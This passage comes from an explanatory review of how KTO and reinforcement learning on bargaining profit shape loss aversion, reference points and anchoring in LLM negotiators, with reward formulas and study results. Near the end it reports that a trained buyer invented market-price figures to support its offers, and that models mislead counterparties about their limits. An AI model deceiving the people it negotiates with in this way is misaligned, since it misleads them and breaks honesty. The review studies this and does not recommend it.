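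The experiment used no ratings from real people, and the benefit depended heavily on how often the judge recognised each bias. The method beat ordinary training by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but its advantage was at most one point on the four recognised less than 55% of the time. Loss aversion and the endowment effect were among the 29 biases, but a good average does not mean that the method worked for both.

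Giving a rating less weight can also override a preference the rater really holds. Someone who would refuse a coin flip to win $1,100 or lose $1,000 may want a negotiator that would refuse it too, so a less loss-averse agent is not necessarily better for them. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this danger of paternalism.

### KTO, an objective based on prospect theory

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) in 2024, which tunes a model on answers that people have labelled good or bad. Its formula uses the reference point and value function of prospect theory. The gains and losses in the formula are not the model's winnings, so the link to prospect theory is no reason to expect KTO to make a model loss-averse.

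For each labelled answer, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives the answer divided by the probability it gave before tuning. The reference point z is a measure of how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour overall. The value of the answer is then

v = λ_D · S(c(r − z)), if the answer is good

v = λ_U · S(c(z − r)), if the answer is bad

S is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for ratings, and c sets how steep it is. Training increases these values by making good answers more likely and bad answers less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each of the two kinds of label counts, and they count equally when both weights are 1.

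Suppose the model can accept or refuse a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10, and the labels mark accepting as good and refusing as bad. KTO then makes the model more willing to accept. Doubling λ_U pushes it even more strongly away from refusing, so a "loss-averse" objective would make the model less loss-averse. If the labels instead marked refusing as good, the model would learn to refuse, but other tuning methods would produce the same result with those labels. KTO's effect on a model's λ in gambles therefore depends mainly on which choices people label as good.

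### A buyer rewarded for profit

Reinforcement learning on bargaining profit needs no human ratings, because a program can calculate the profit from the final price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from an online shop's price records. When the buyer reached a deal, its reward was

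R = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

When the budget is $50 and the cost is $30, the buyer gets a reward of 0.75 for a price of $35, and zero for a price of $50 or no deal. If the cost is above the budget, any deal has a negative reward, so the buyer should walk away. Offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software stopped it from selling below cost. The seller did not learn during training, so any change in the results came from the buyer.

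The buyer learned by negotiating repeatedly over the same product, without being shown a good strategy. The training algorithm compared the reward from each negotiation with the average across those negotiations. If four negotiations earned 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, the average would be 0.25, and the algorithm would make the messages and offers in the first negotiation more likely and those in the last two less likely.

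In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer learned to make much lower opening offers. By round 20, these were so low that many negotiations failed. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and the deal rate recovered. From about round 30 it lowered them again, but this time it kept the seller negotiating and reached a deal about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion, but the buyer's prices and messages changed together, so the results do not show how much the messages contributed.

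Average profit is enough to explain the return to higher openings, without assuming that the buyer fears an impasse. Suppose a very low opening wins 90% of the possible gain but leads to a deal only 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.27. A more moderate opening that wins 60% of the gain and succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.48, so even a buyer with no loss aversion (λ = 1) would learn to prefer it.

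In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product with a list price of $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and paid $56; after training, it opened at $10 and paid $30. Its average reward across 128 new products rose from 0.013 to 0.766. Against a different seller, GPT-5.4, its average reward was 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. But it reached a deal in only 75% of those negotiations, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4.

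### Smaller models, and a reward that worked against itself

Microsoft's SocialRL, the training method in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, produced similar changes in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. In a simulated marketplace, the buyer's mean opening offer fell from 95.6% to 36.1% of its reservation price, the most it was willing to pay. The share of its opening messages that revealed this limit or its budget fell from 62% to almost zero.

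In negotiations over classified advertisements, reinforcement learning alone did not work. The untrained buyer opened below its target price only 3% of the time, so there were too few low openings to reward. The researchers first trained it to imitate example negotiations, which raised that share to 71%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78%.

Reinforcement learning can also make a negotiator settle for less. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but lowered the models' share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

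### A reference point inside the reward

The group behind the 30-billion-parameter buyer also trained a seller. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the seller had seven messages to divide among three buyers and could sell to only one. All three buyers ran on a frozen copy of the buyer trained in the earlier experiment. The seller's reward for a deal was

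R = (price − cost) / (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1

The seller first learned not to sell below cost, then to close more deals, and finally to hold out for prices near the list price and find the buyer with the most money. In completed deals, its share of the possible gain up to the list price rose from 4.8% to 70.0%. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 35.5% to 82.8%.

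The cap at 1 makes the list price a reference point, because the reward rises with each extra dollar up to that price and not beyond it. In one negotiation, a product cost $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The seller sold it for $32.50, which earned a reward of 0.847. The buyer could have paid $38.37, but any price above $34.99 would have earned no more reward than $34.99.

The seller would look extremely loss-averse in a test that compares its effort above and below the list price, but it could simply be doing what its reward encourages. The buyer's reward creates a similar confound at the budget. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, saving one more dollar adds 0.05 to the reward, whereas offering $51 lowers it by a full point. A buyer trained this way should avoid going even slightly over budget, whatever its λ is in other choices.

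The table compares average rewards before and after training with those of the best model that had no such training. The rewards and opponents differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Trained negotiator | Before | After | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, 30 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 (GPT-5.4) |
| Seller with three buyers, 30 billion | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.12 (GPT-5.1) |
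| SocialRL buyer in marketplace, 4 billion | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 (GPT-5.5) |
| SocialRL in classified advertisements, 4 billion | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 (GPT-5.5) |

### New tactics or new preferences

These four studies of reinforcement learning track rewards, opening offers, deals and shares of the gains. None reports λ or the gap between selling and buying prices before and after training. Itzhak and colleagues scored loss aversion and the endowment effect in tuned models, but their scores are not estimates of λ, and they did not train negotiators.

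SocialRL provides indirect evidence that training mainly teaches tactics for a particular kind of game. Training in the marketplace game raised the model's score in the classified advertisements game, which is also about a single price, from 0.318 to 0.502. But its score in a job negotiation with five terms fell from 0.479 to 0.371, and its average score across the five other games hardly changed. If training had made the model less reluctant to lose a deal in general, its scores in the other games would probably have improved more.

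Rewarding a model for profit should weaken a reference-point effect if the effect lowers the model's profit during training. For example, a buyer that refuses good offers because it once paid less will earn less than one that accepts them. But the training has to include such cases, because the model won't be trained to ignore an earlier purchase price if the prompts never mention one.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and receives a final offer of $90. In half the prompts it last paid $60 for the item, and in the other half $85. With m = 0.5, λ = 2 and a value of zero for no deal, the carpenter's formula values the offer at −20 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the buyer refuses the first and accepts the second. If it accepted both after training, the earlier price would no longer influence this decision. If it still refused only the first, the earlier price would still be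 its reference point, despite the new tactics. Refusing both would suggest that it had learned to hold out even when doing so can't get it a better price.

Training could also create an apparent endowment effect. Tak and colleagues' small Qwen3 model had an average buying price of $7.89 and a selling price of $5.17. If training in bargaining halved the buying price to about $3.95 and left the selling price unchanged, the model would ask about $1.20 more as a seller than it offered as a buyer, as people tend to do. Owning the item would still have no effect on how much the model valued it.

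### Learning to anchor the other side

Training teaches models to open with the kind of offer that people use as an anchor. Before training, the SocialRL buyer gave in to an asking price of $275. After training, it opened at $150 for the same item, raised its offer to $165, rejected $250 and accepted $190. The trained seller with three buyers instead kept repeating its list price of $34.99 while one buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50.

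These offers worked, but they may not have distorted the other side's estimate of value. The buyer that paid $32.50 had a budget of $38.37, so it made a profit by giving in to a seller that would not lower its price.

SocialRL's buyer also learned to support its offers with claims about market prices. These claims appeared in 3.7% of its messages before training and 29.6% after it imitated the example negotiations. The buyer had no information about comparable prices, so it invented some of them. Untrained models already mislead the other side about their limits, and a reward based only on the final outcome does not discourage this.

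All the opponents in these experiments were models, so the results do not show how well the learned tactics would work on people. A person may ignore an invented figure for a used bicycle if they can look up the price, but otherwise they may take the figure as fair and feel that paying more is a loss.
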